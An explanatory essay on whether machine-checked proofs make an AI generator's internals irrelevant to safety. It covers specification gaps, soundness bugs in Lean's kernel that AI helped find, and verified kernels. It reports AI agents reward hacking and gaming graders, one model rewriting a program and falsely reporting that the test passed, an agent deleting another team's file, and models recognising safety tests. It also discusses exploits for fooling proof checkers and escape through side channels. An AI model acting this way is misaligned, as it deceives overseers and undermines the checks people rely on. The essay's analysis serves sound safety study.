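The theorem is about a particular compiled program that runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, has a fixed amount of memory, and contains all its library code instead of loading some of it at startup. It therefore doesn't cover faults that appear only when two threads use the same memory at once, or parts of the library that the entry point never reaches. The copy of the library on a laptop is usually compiled for a different kind of processor, so the theorem doesn't cover that copy either. The theorem also assumes that Linux behaves as the model describes. It doesn't establish that the output is right, so a decoder that turned every photograph grey could satisfy it.

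OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or around 33 lines per instruction. The project took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4, but the seL4 proof establishes much more, namely that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires.

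Failed proofs were also useful. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude patched bugs it found, and where a proof needed a patch, the proof covers the patched code, not the version people had been running. Some targets have no proof, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can attempt one.

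Verifying compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler. Leip (2026) gives this as a reason for taking the same approach to programs for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) applies the approach to the library behind the messaging app Signal. Its theorems cover crashes and also security properties such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that a user has to trust. Those lines specify the software and describe the processor.

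### Why opacity seems not to matter

Tegmark compares generating and checking a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, where the needle is hard to find but easy to recognise. Nobody can say in advance how long the search for a proof will take, or whether it will succeed, but checking a finished proof only means going through steps that are already written down. A generator that is usually wrong can therefore still be useful, provided that it is sometimes right and the checker takes little compute to run.

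The guarantee also holds when the generator changes. Klaus and colleagues verified cryptographic code using AI provers from two companies alongside handwritten proofs, sometimes in the same file. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof. The team concludes that AI output "cannot compromise soundness". If a company retrains or replaces its model, the accepted proofs remain valid, and nobody has to redo a study of the model's internals. An explanation of how one network works, by contrast, might not apply to the next.

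With a sound checker, people also don't have to settle what goals the network has. Researchers disagree about whether a language model has goals at all, and about how to find out. For Omohundro, the main attraction is being able to leave that question open, because people may have to deal with models whose makers they don't know or don't trust.

Supporters argue that if people accept checked work from human minds they cannot read, it would be odd to refuse it from a network only because they cannot read that either. Mathematicians checked Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by reading it, and they did not need to examine his brain or know how he had found the proof. Similarly, in Tegmark's rocket example, engineers who verified Bengio's code would not need a theory of how he thinks.

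This comparison is fair for correctness. It is less reassuring about safety, since people do not let a stranger work unsupervised in a laboratory just because they plan to check the results.

### What supporters concede about specifications

None of these reasons helps if the specification is wrong, as careful supporters admit. Omohundro calls the choice of rules "absolutely essential and not at all trivial". He would start with rules people already follow, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and turn them into a form computers can check. For software, he lists basic properties that many programs could share, including no memory errors, no leaks of private information and no race conditions (faults that depend on which of two threads acts first). He thinks coarse rules like these are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. The library proofs show both the promise and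 the difficulty of this plan. They rule out memory errors for hundreds of entry points, but they assume a single thread and so don't cover race conditions.

Kleppmann expects AI to help write specifications too, by translating between ordinary and formal language. He grants that the translation could lose subtleties, but considers this "a manageable risk". The evidence so far is mixed. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of successful vericoding answers and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The programs that met these specifications had solved a different problem from the intended one. In mathematics, Novaknown reports that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October 2026 did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

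People who verify software for a living consider writing the specification the main effort. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue shared by several threads. Before anyone can prove anything about it, someone has to decide whether the goal is memory safety, first-in-first-out order or something else, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations count as a single step. The checker cannot establish whether these decisions were right or whether the mathematical model matches the real program. In the cryptographic project, people still designed the specifications and chose the abstractions.

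Chaudhuri and colleagues instead have an AI agent draft the specifications under human guidance, and their system then accepts only proofs of the approved version. The people who approve the specifications have far less to read than the proof. Reading the 26,000 trusted lines at ten seconds each would take about nine working days, though ten seconds is not long to decide whether a definition means what it should.

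## The case that the generator's workings still matter

Hardly anyone disputes the correctness reading, but the critics below reject the further step to the safety reading. Those who work on formal verification value checking but think it covers only some of what can go wrong. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, think it is dangerous to run any powerful system that nobody understands.

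### Gaps that a proof leaves open

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds separates four levels: properties, which are things that should always or never be true; the specification, which describes what the system does; the implementation, which does it; and reality, which is the level people care about. Mistakes can enter between any level and the next.

Suppose the desired property of a drug pump is that the patient never receives more than 10 ml in an hour. The specification allows the motor 100 steps an hour, because each step is supposed to deliver 0.1 ml. The implementation is the code that counts the steps. A proof can establish that the code never allows a 101st step in an hour. But if a worn valve lets through 0.15 ml at each step, the patient can receive 15 ml in an hour even though the proof is correct.

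Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test programs on random inputs. He likes formal verification but thinks people claim too much for it. Some hope to prove things about the network itself, but even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A proof that treated those parameters as exact real numbers would be easier but irrelevant, because computers round. On an ordinary machine, the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 depends slightly on which two numbers are added first. Checking outputs requires no proof about the network, so these problems don't weaken the argument for it.

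His next objection does damage it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a plan in which a verifier proves that a system is safe, given a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the model matches the world. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Such a proof would involve quantum chemistry and, he says, something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather people asked directly which threats worry them and why those threats would or wouldn't materialise. He therefore denies premise 4 for such tasks, because nobody can write the specification that the checker would need. Other critics extend the objection to the physical world in general, though Omohundro answers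 that he mainly wants proofs of more mundane things.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, as Kleppmann and Tegmark propose, but he doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of the networks. He expects people to go on using networks directly for a "residual" of tasks, because ordinary programs are unlikely to outperform machine learning at what it does best. He also thinks a tool is easy to turn into an agent. Someone can ask the tool which action would be best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and run this in a loop. Premise 3 then fails unless a checker examines every command.

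### Proof assistants and dishonest authors

Hatfield-Dodds mostly worries about what a proof actually proves. Max von Hippel, a co-founder of the software company Benchify, also worries about the checker. In *Lies, damned lies, and proofs* (2026), he and his co-author argue that proof assistants were not built to withstand an author trying to get a bad proof accepted.

One of their examples is ACL2, a proof assistant with a command that opens a "trust me" section, in which the user takes over responsibility for soundness. They use it to make ACL2 accept that 1 + 1 = 3. People would expect a human colleague to use the command honestly, and a reviewer would look closely at any file that contained it. The co-authors instead assume that the colleague is an AI that tends to *reward hack*, that is, to exploit flaws in a test rather than do the task. Lean, another proof assistant, doesn't share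 ACL2's reputation for loose rules, but it lets users write programs that change its notation and automate its proofs, and the co-authors think these programs could hide similar tricks.

Some proof assistants have also accepted contradictions without any such command. When the post appeared, the public bug tracker for one of them, Agda, listed 9 open and 74 closed reports under "false". A single contradiction makes every statement provable. For example, if 1 = 0 is a theorem, multiplying both sides by a − b gives a − b = 0, so any two numbers are equal.

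Most of the post is about proofs that are valid but useless to the person who asked for them. In one experiment, an early version of Google's Gemini was given a sorting program with a deliberate mistake and asked to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version, and reported that the test had passed. A translation from Python into Lean may come with a proof that it preserves what every program does, but only on the assumption that the program eventually stops. A proof may also use the axiom of choice, which can establish that something exists without giving any way to compute it. Such a proof is valid, and the checker should accept it, but it doesn't help a user who wanted an algorithm to run.

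Von Hippel and his co-author expect an AI to drift towards whichever of these routes is easiest. That is a claim about the generator, and it makes the distinction Appel and colleagues drew between accidents and attacks relevant again. Von Hippel and his co-author therefore doubt premise 1 in practice and premise 2 in general.

Readers of the post replied that the weakness is fixable. One argued that Lean's developers have had other priorities, that its kernel has no known holes, and that theorem provers are still closer to withstanding attack than anything else. The same reader later pointed to a new Lean tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors. The co-authors agree that hardening the core of a proof assistant is worthwhile. But Jason Rute (2025) complained on the Lean community's forum that Lean had no clear notion of "correctness" for adversarial cases such as an AI proof. *Can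 you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026) describes Von Hippel's later bet that within a year a false "proof" will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

### What these critics still want from checking

In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel says he works on AI-assisted verification because it solves some of the safety problems that AI poses, and he knows of no better solution to those. He adds that it does nothing about companies that use AI for profitable things that are risky for society, such as gambling on house prices in prediction markets. A proof that the gambling software works as specified would not address that risk.

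*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), an essay by another advocate of formal methods, takes a similar position. It compares verification to a slice of Swiss cheese, one layer of defence with holes that other layers must cover. A proof shows that code meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. It also doesn't rule out *side channels*, which are routes the specification ignores, such as leaks through a program's running time.

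The essay also proposes a way to make premise 3 true. The AI would be confined to a box and could affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by its overseers. The author thinks this is worth building because AI may become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes extremely dangerous, but concedes that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably still escape through side channels. The author is much more confident about *pure functions*, which take an input and return an output without changing anything else, than about code that acts on its surroundings. The author expects any specification of human values to fail once a powerful system searches for ways around it.

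Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is more optimistic about where the boundary lies. He argues that people should check the question and leave checking the answer to the verifier, though he thinks deciding what to ask may be the part people can't delegate.

### Opacity as the danger

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) is about general-purpose models that people talk to and increasingly allow to act, not proof checkers. He says that when such a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another or why it sometimes makes mistakes. For the same reason, nobody can reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out.

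Amodei thinks it is worth testing how a model behaves, but points out that this works badly for detecting deception, since a deceptive model would try to pass. He compares it to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He therefore wants evidence from inside the network.

In 2025 he conceded that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real use, and that he could sympathise with people who found the theoretical arguments laughably unconvincing. He blamed this lack of evidence on opacity too, since nobody could look inside a model and catch it doing either. His argument is a fair reason to develop better instruments, but it isn't evidence that they would find anything, because we would also see no evidence if the models were harmless.

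Amodei has since reported, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internals so that it would treat a test as real, it behaved worse. He now says that looking inside a model is especially valuable because it may help people work out what the model would do in situations that nobody can stage. Someone who opens a watch that ticks normally today may likewise see that it will fail next month.

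*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) cites what it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that was evaluating them. If that account is right, the agents acted outside premise 3 and also threatened premise 1. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, lists three things that determine whether people lose control of a model: how well they can look inside it, how carefully they train it, and whether they are willing to hold it back.

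The worry about models that behave well only during tests does not apply to a property that a checker verifies in every output. A safety test samples a model's behaviour, and testers have to assume the rest is similar. A proof checker examines every proof it accepts, so behaving well for the first thousand proofs would not help a network get a bad one accepted later. Amodei's case therefore applies only if the output differs in some way the specification omits, the network acts without a check, or the task has no checker. Summaries, conversation and advice, which are a large part of what people use these models for, have no checker. His position is consistent with Anthropic's use of Lean to confirm Claude's proofs.

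He mentions one case in which a correct answer would not be enough. The law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of this work. A checker could require a stated reason for each decision, but whether that was the real reason depends on how the generator reached the decision.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating an AI's output from evaluating the process that produced it. Evaluating the process matters most where people can't judge the output well. Carlsmith doesn't think this always requires examining the network's internals. If the AI is not *scheming*, meaning deliberately misleading people about how it will behave, he thinks careful study of its behaviour could be extremely powerful even without much transparency.

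*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring about AI that is not scheming. It argues that research on making AI safe includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems doing this research could then produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if they had no hidden aims. If this is right, premise 4 is false for the work needed to establish that a generator is safe.

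One can also accept Amodei's diagnosis without accepting his remedy. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that the kind of research he favours can supply the understanding he wants.

### The argument from unsettled choices

None of these critics makes the following argument in full, but most of what they say supports part of it. A generator's *dispositions* are its tendencies to produce some outputs rather than others.

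1. Several outputs meet the specification, and they differ in ways that matter to someone.
2. The generator's dispositions settle which of them people get.
3. Nobody knows those dispositions.

Therefore, an unknown factor settles part of the outcome.

A little probability shows why a sound checker does not help with step 2. Let p(y) be the chance that the generator proposes output y on any one attempt, and let p(A) be the chance that it proposes something the checker accepts. If the system keeps trying until an output passes, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it delivers an acceptable output y is

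p(y) / p(A).

Checking removes wrong outputs but keeps the relative odds of the acceptable ones, because it divides each one's chance by the same number. Suppose the network that arranged the 8,052 seats produces 2 rows of 4,026 on 30% of attempts, 66 rows of 122 on 10%, and a wrong product on the other 60%. After checking, the organiser gets the two enormous rows 75% of the time and the sensible 66-row layout 25% of the time, the same three-to-one ratio as before. A stricter specification would leave fewer acceptable outputs, but the network would still set the odds among them.

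The conclusion in some versions of the argument, that this happens in every outcome, is too strong. When the task is to factor 8051, the network could determine only the order of the factors. When the task is to prove a fixed theorem, it determines which proof people get. That hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, though it may matter a lot to someone who wants to understand why.

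Step 3 is also less secure than it sounds. The organiser doesn't know how the network works, but could run it a thousand times and find that it favours two long rows. That is enough for many purposes, but not if the network behaves differently in cases nobody has tried, which is what concerns Amodei.

An unknown factor isn't necessarily harmful either. A coin toss is unpredictable, and people accept it when they don't mind either result. An unknown factor becomes worrying when it tilts a very large number of outputs the same way. The bad habits of a thousand programmers partly cancel out because each programmer has different ones, but a thousand copies of one network all have the same habits. Amodei makes the related point that AI systems relied on to keep one another in check may fail together, because companies train them in similar ways, perhaps from a small number of base models.

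A defender can deny step 1 for a particular task, which amounts to asserting premise 2, or can let something other than the generator choose among the outputs that pass. How good either answer is depends on the facts of the case.

### The disputed questions

1. Does a checker still reject every wrong output when a capable AI is searching for anything it will accept?
2. How often does a formal specification fail to say what the people who wanted it meant?
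3. How much can go wrong through properties that the specification never mentions, such as running time?
4. When many outputs pass, do the generator's leanings make a difference that matters, and can another way of choosing remove it?
5. What can a generator change in the world while it searches, before a checker has accepted anything?
6. How many of the tasks that people want AI to do can have an adequate checker at all?
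7. Would understanding the generator reveal what checking misses, or would better specifications, isolation and behavioural tests do the job as well?

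## Does a checker stay reliable when a capable AI searches for what it accepts?

In reply to von Hippel and his co-author, one reader pointed out that Lean's kernel had no known holes. In July 2026, people working with AI found several. Klaus and colleagues had relied on the kernel in May when they ruled out any threat to soundness from AI-written proofs.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

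The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Despite extensive testing, no one has found an exception.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing part of a proof, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it. This was the kind of independent check that the de Bruijn criterion calls for.

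A week later, Lean's chief architect published a report explaining what went wrong (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan had reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement no sound system can prove. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after he reported it.

The bug was in how the kernel handles new types of data. A Lean user can define a family tree, for example, as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. Because this type appears inside a list in its own definition, the kernel rewrites the definition in a simpler form. For one unusual kind of definition, the rewriting dropped an expression, so the kernel never checked whether that expression made sense. nanoda did check it, but an unrelated bug meant that nanoda failed to verify a name in expressions that pick one component out of a record. The disproof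 used both bugs, since the expression that the official kernel dropped was one that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

Both bugs were programming mistakes, and de Moura stresses that there is no flaw in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean text could not have triggered the official kernel's bug, because the part of Lean that translates it for the kernel rejects the bad expression. The exploit needs a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel, so some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura calls this misguided, since an attacker could skip the translator and write Lean's stored files directly. The kernel itself has to reject bad definitions.

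*Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, credits Kumar with discovering the kernel bug and treats his proof as a demonstration of it. The case is therefore evidence of what a person can do with an AI's help, not of an AI deceiving its user. Nanoda's bug had become public only about a week before the kernel bug report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

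### More bugs, and a tool for dishonest proofs

Early in 2026, people using Claude had already found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Three days before Kumar's disproof, Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found another way to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of False, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and they found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August, lists fixes for five soundness bugs in all, and for a sixth fault that may have been one.

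How much these bugs matter depends on how people run the check. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs whose author may be dishonest. The user writes the theorem in their own file. Comparator exports the submitted proof as plain data, confirms that it proves the user's theorem, and has a kernel check it in a separate process, where the author's programs cannot interfere. Hulin's bug works only if a hostile program runs in the same process as the kernel, so it could not be used to get an invalid proof past comparator. Two of the five bugs could be, the Collatz bug and one in how the kernel recognised propositions, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

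Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few bugs of this kind for many years. He works on Lean at the Lean FRO, which develops it, and he attributes the short spike in 2026 to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs. The same ability helps defenders, since every bug that Selsam's search found now has a fix. The bugs don't make earlier theorems doubtful as a group, because anyone can run the old proofs through the repaired kernel. But they show that premise 1 was false of Lean's official kernel in June 2026, when people were already relying on it.

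### Why a low error rate is not enough

Suppose a kernel has a bug that a careless generator would trigger by accident once in 10¹² attempts. Over a million attempts, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. Most people would happily accept that.

But the figure of 10⁻¹² describes the kernel and the careless generator together. Let E be the set of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and let p(y) again be the chance that the generator proposes output y on any one attempt. The chance of a false acceptance on that attempt is

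p(E) = the sum of p(y) over every y in E.

The checker's code determines E, and the generator determines p. If the checker is sound, E is empty and the sum is zero for every generator, so correctness doesn't depend on the generator. If E has even one member, the sum can be anything from 0 to 1. It reaches 1 if the generator finds that member and proposes it every time.

The difficulty of the task matters as well. Let p(C) be the chance that the generator proposes a correct proof. Among the outputs that pass, the share of wrong ones is

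p(E) / (p(E) + p(C)).

If the careless generator proves an easy theorem on one attempt in ten, only about one accepted proof in 10¹¹ is wrong. If the theorem is so hard that the generator finds a correct proof once in 10¹⁵ attempts, the checker accepts a thousand wrong proofs for every correct one. If the statement is false, p(C) is zero and every accepted proof is wrong. A small flaw in the checker therefore does the most damage when someone leaves a generator running on a famous open problem until a proof passes.

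Rewarding the generator for acceptance makes the original figure even less useful. If each round of training doubled the odds of whatever the checker accepted in the previous round, a trick with odds of one in 10¹² would reach roughly even odds after 40 rounds, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹². Training can only reward a trick that the network has tried, and at one in 10¹² the network would hardly ever try this one by chance. But Lean's source code is public, and Hulin's and Selsam's results show that a model can help find such bugs when directed to. A network that searched for them on its own would not depend on chance either.

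Appel and colleagues used Twelf for years without trouble, but that experience has the same limit as evidence. Honest authors rarely write proofs that come near E, so even millions of their proofs reveal very little about it.

### How much generators differ in their willingness to cheat

If p(E) depends on the generator, then models given the same tasks and the same checks should cheat at different rates. The security company Gray Swan measured this for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The company gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated to complete them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for several models that the tracker's front page leaves out.

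| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. The estimates are rough, so the order of neighbouring models means little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, which also scored 4.1%, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But this uncertainty cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

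These tasks had much weaker checks than a proof kernel, and the rates include behavior other than fooling a checker. Faisal reports that in one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. We therefore can't use the table to estimate how often a model would pass off a false proof in Lean. It does show that the amount of cheating on the same set of checks can differ greatly between models.

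The rate of cheating can also change while the model stays the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammates' work to see. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

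A low rate measured on agents working alone could therefore poorly predict the rate for the same agents working in a group. Vaid's finding also makes Kumar's uncertainty more interesting. Developers publish bug reports so that users can protect themselves, but a model can read those reports too, and some users will still be running the old version.

Models have helped find kernel bugs, and they have cheated on weaker checks, but nobody seems to have caught one cheating a kernel of its own accord. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. One reason may be that exploiting a kernel takes much more work than changing a test file, and for many theorems an honest proof is probably still easier. If so, the lack of known cases will become less reassuring as models get better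 at finding bugs, especially for problems they can't solve honestly.

### Whether a second kernel helps

The obvious response to an imperfect kernel is to add another. Suppose the careless generator fools each of two kernels once in 10¹² attempts. If their errors are independent, it fools both on one attempt in

10¹² × 10¹² = 10²⁴,

and the risk over a million attempts falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁸. But this multiplication is correct only if a proof that fools the first kernel is no more likely than any other to fool the second. Without that assumption, the rule is

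P(both accept a wrong proof) = P(first accepts it) × P(second accepts it, given that the first did).

The Collatz case shows two ways for the last factor to rise from 10⁻¹² to 1. The first is a shared bug. Mario Carneiro's kernel lean4lean had the same bug as the official one because its code for these data types was translated from the official code, so both kernels would have accepted a proof that used this bug alone. The second is a proof that exploits a different bug in each kernel. nanoda did not share the official kernel's bug, but the proof also exploited a bug of nanoda's. The official kernel did not check part of the proof, so that part could contain anything, including something designed for nanoda.

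Against a deliberate search, the costs of finding a bug in each kernel add up, so multiplying the kernels' failure probabilities overstates the protection. If it takes $10,000 of computing to find a usable bug in one kernel, two kernels might cost an attacker $20,000 plus the work of fitting the exploits together. That is a real obstacle, but far smaller than a factor of 10¹² suggests. The pair is sound as long as no wrong proof belongs to both kernels' sets E, even though each kernel alone is not sound. In that case, the generator's intentions again make no difference.

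Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks it is misguided to store every proof in full for independent checking, as Lean and Coq do (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). He compares the stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, and that then doesn't start when it is needed. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and the independent checker nanoda had just missed this one.

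Paulson adds that storing proofs, which was meant as a safeguard, caused Lean's bug. Systems that store proofs tend to build a lot into the kernel, including the rules for new data types, where Lean's bug was. Several soundness bugs in Rocq likewise came from kernel code for recursive functions and pattern matching. Isabelle's kernel contains only a few basic rules. Its developers construct data types and recursive functions from those rules, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can stop a definition from working but cannot make the kernel accept a contradiction. Paulson admits that this work is tedious, that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, and that for all he knows someone will find a monstrous new one tomorrow.

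De Moura, by contrast, sees the episode as support for using independent checkers. Getting the disproof past both kernels took two different bugs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so the current version would have rejected it. He also reports that nanoda caught all the further mistakes from the search with OpenAI, including the one that would have got past comparator on its own.

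That last point is the best evidence for separate kernels, and it appeared two days after Paulson wrote. It doesn't quite refute him, because people found those bugs by looking for them, not because nanoda rejected a theorem that everyone had believed. But for a user who expects attacks, it makes little difference whether a second kernel has ever caught a false proof in practice, as long as it blocks the known exploits. Paulson's comparison also leaves out that people can check stored proofs with kernels written later, so a false proof has to get past each new kernel that someone tries.

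However, Paulson seems right about the cause of the Collatz bug, and Lean's developers are acting on much the same advice. They are simplifying the rules a kernel must implement, and one of them, Arthur Adjedj, is also working on simpler kernels. Lean can have both a smaller kernel and a second one. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends Candle, a version of the HOL Light proof assistant that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Lean has since moved in that direction too.

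### Kernels that come with a proof

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a verified kernel that Lean began shipping with in October. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof of its consistency under Breitner's close supervision, so an opaque network wrote part of the machinery for checking opaque networks. Users don't have to trust Claude for this if the proof is right.

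The proof builds a model. In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a member of that type. Whatever definitions and theorems con-leche accepts, the types can be interpreted as sets so that each accepted proof is a member of the set for its statement. The statement "False" becomes the empty set, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it, because that proof would have to be a member of a set with no members. This argument covers every input, however clever, and rules out programming mistakes that make a kernel inconsistent. Both bugs in the Collatz case were mistakes of this kind.

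The argument assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Earlier work, described in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026), had established that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with a further axiom, that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove that they exist. The paper goes further and proves that Lean and this set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture is a statement of this kind, so a genuine disproof in Lean would mean that this set theory, which mathematicians have studied for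 decades, also disproves it. The consistency of this set theory is a modest assumption compared with trusting thousands of lines of kernel code.

There is also a circularity, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. If that proof were wrong, it would have to exploit a flaw in the official kernel, as the Collatz disproof did. People can also check the proof with other kernels, which makes an undetected error less likely but not impossible.

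The software that turns con-leche into a running program is a more likely source of trouble. The consistency proof covers the code as Lean's logic defines it, but the computer runs what Lean's compiler produced, and the two can differ. The security company Trail of Bits found such a difference while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a text. When the requested part starts extremely far past the end of the text, the function should by definition return nothing, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that, Fermat's Last Theorem. This required a command that lets compiled code settle a step of the proof. The kernel was not at fault, and listing the proof's axioms in Lean would have shown an extra one for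 the compiler. But a verified kernel is compiled code too. In *who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes also reports a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

Breitner responded by building con-ron. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the Rust version follows con-leche's algorithm. The two kernels use the same algorithm but different compilers and runtimes, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both would have the same fault. This pair is better designed than two kernels that merely have different authors, because each covers a specific weakness of the other. Still, the Collatz disproof did not depend on two kernels having the same fault, and a mistake in the consistency proof would affect both con-leche and con-ron. Lean now offers one command that runs a proof through con-leche, con-ron, nanoda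 and lean4lean. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, so the corruption can't produce a wrong answer.

The added safety takes little computing time. Con-leche executes about 69% as many instructions as the official kernel, and it checks Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Breitner recalls that when the Riemann hypothesis proof appeared in November, people rushed to check it with con-leche. Skeptics can no longer object to that proof just by pointing to the July bugs.

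Most proofs have had less attention. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that AI-generated Lean code is an important signal, but only after some further tests, partly because the formal statement may not be the one the author claims. It rejects both the view that a Lean check settles everything and the view that soundness bugs make it nearly worthless. As of mid-November, nobody had run the further tests systematically on OpenAI's large release of mathematical results. Three papers in that release, none of which came with Lean code, have since been retracted for a sign error.

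Size may become the next obstacle. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, but one recent Lean project has more than 50 million, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. At con-leche's speed on Mathlib, checking a billion lines would take about eleven hours. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects this large. Scaling will require more compact files and a way to recheck only the parts that have changed.

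## Does the formal specification say what was meant?

Suppose someone asks a neural network for a sorting program and gives the checker this specification:

For every input list, no number in the output is smaller than the number before it.

If a specification requires only that a program return a list of numbers in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. A perfect proof-checking kernel would correctly accept a proof that this program meets the specification.

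The output must also contain the same items as the input, but that condition is easy to get wrong. Take the input 3, 1, 3, 2. If the output only has to be as long as the input, 1, 1, 1, 1 passes. If it has to contain the same values, 1, 2, 3 passes, although a 3 has gone missing. Even both conditions together allow 1, 1, 2, 3. The condition that works counts the items:

For every value v, v occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input.

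Together with the ordering condition, this allows only 1, 2, 3, 3. For any list of whole numbers, it allows exactly one output.

A human programmer given the first specification would probably still write a proper sorting program, because programmers know what sorting is for. The mistake in the specification does harm only if the generator produces a program that meets the specification but doesn't sort properly, and whether that happens depends on how the generator works.

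Specifications can also demand too much. If this one required the output to be both sorted and identical to the input, no program could meet it for an unsorted list. The user would get nothing and would soon find out why. Mistakes that make the task easier are more dangerous, because the output still passes the check.

### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

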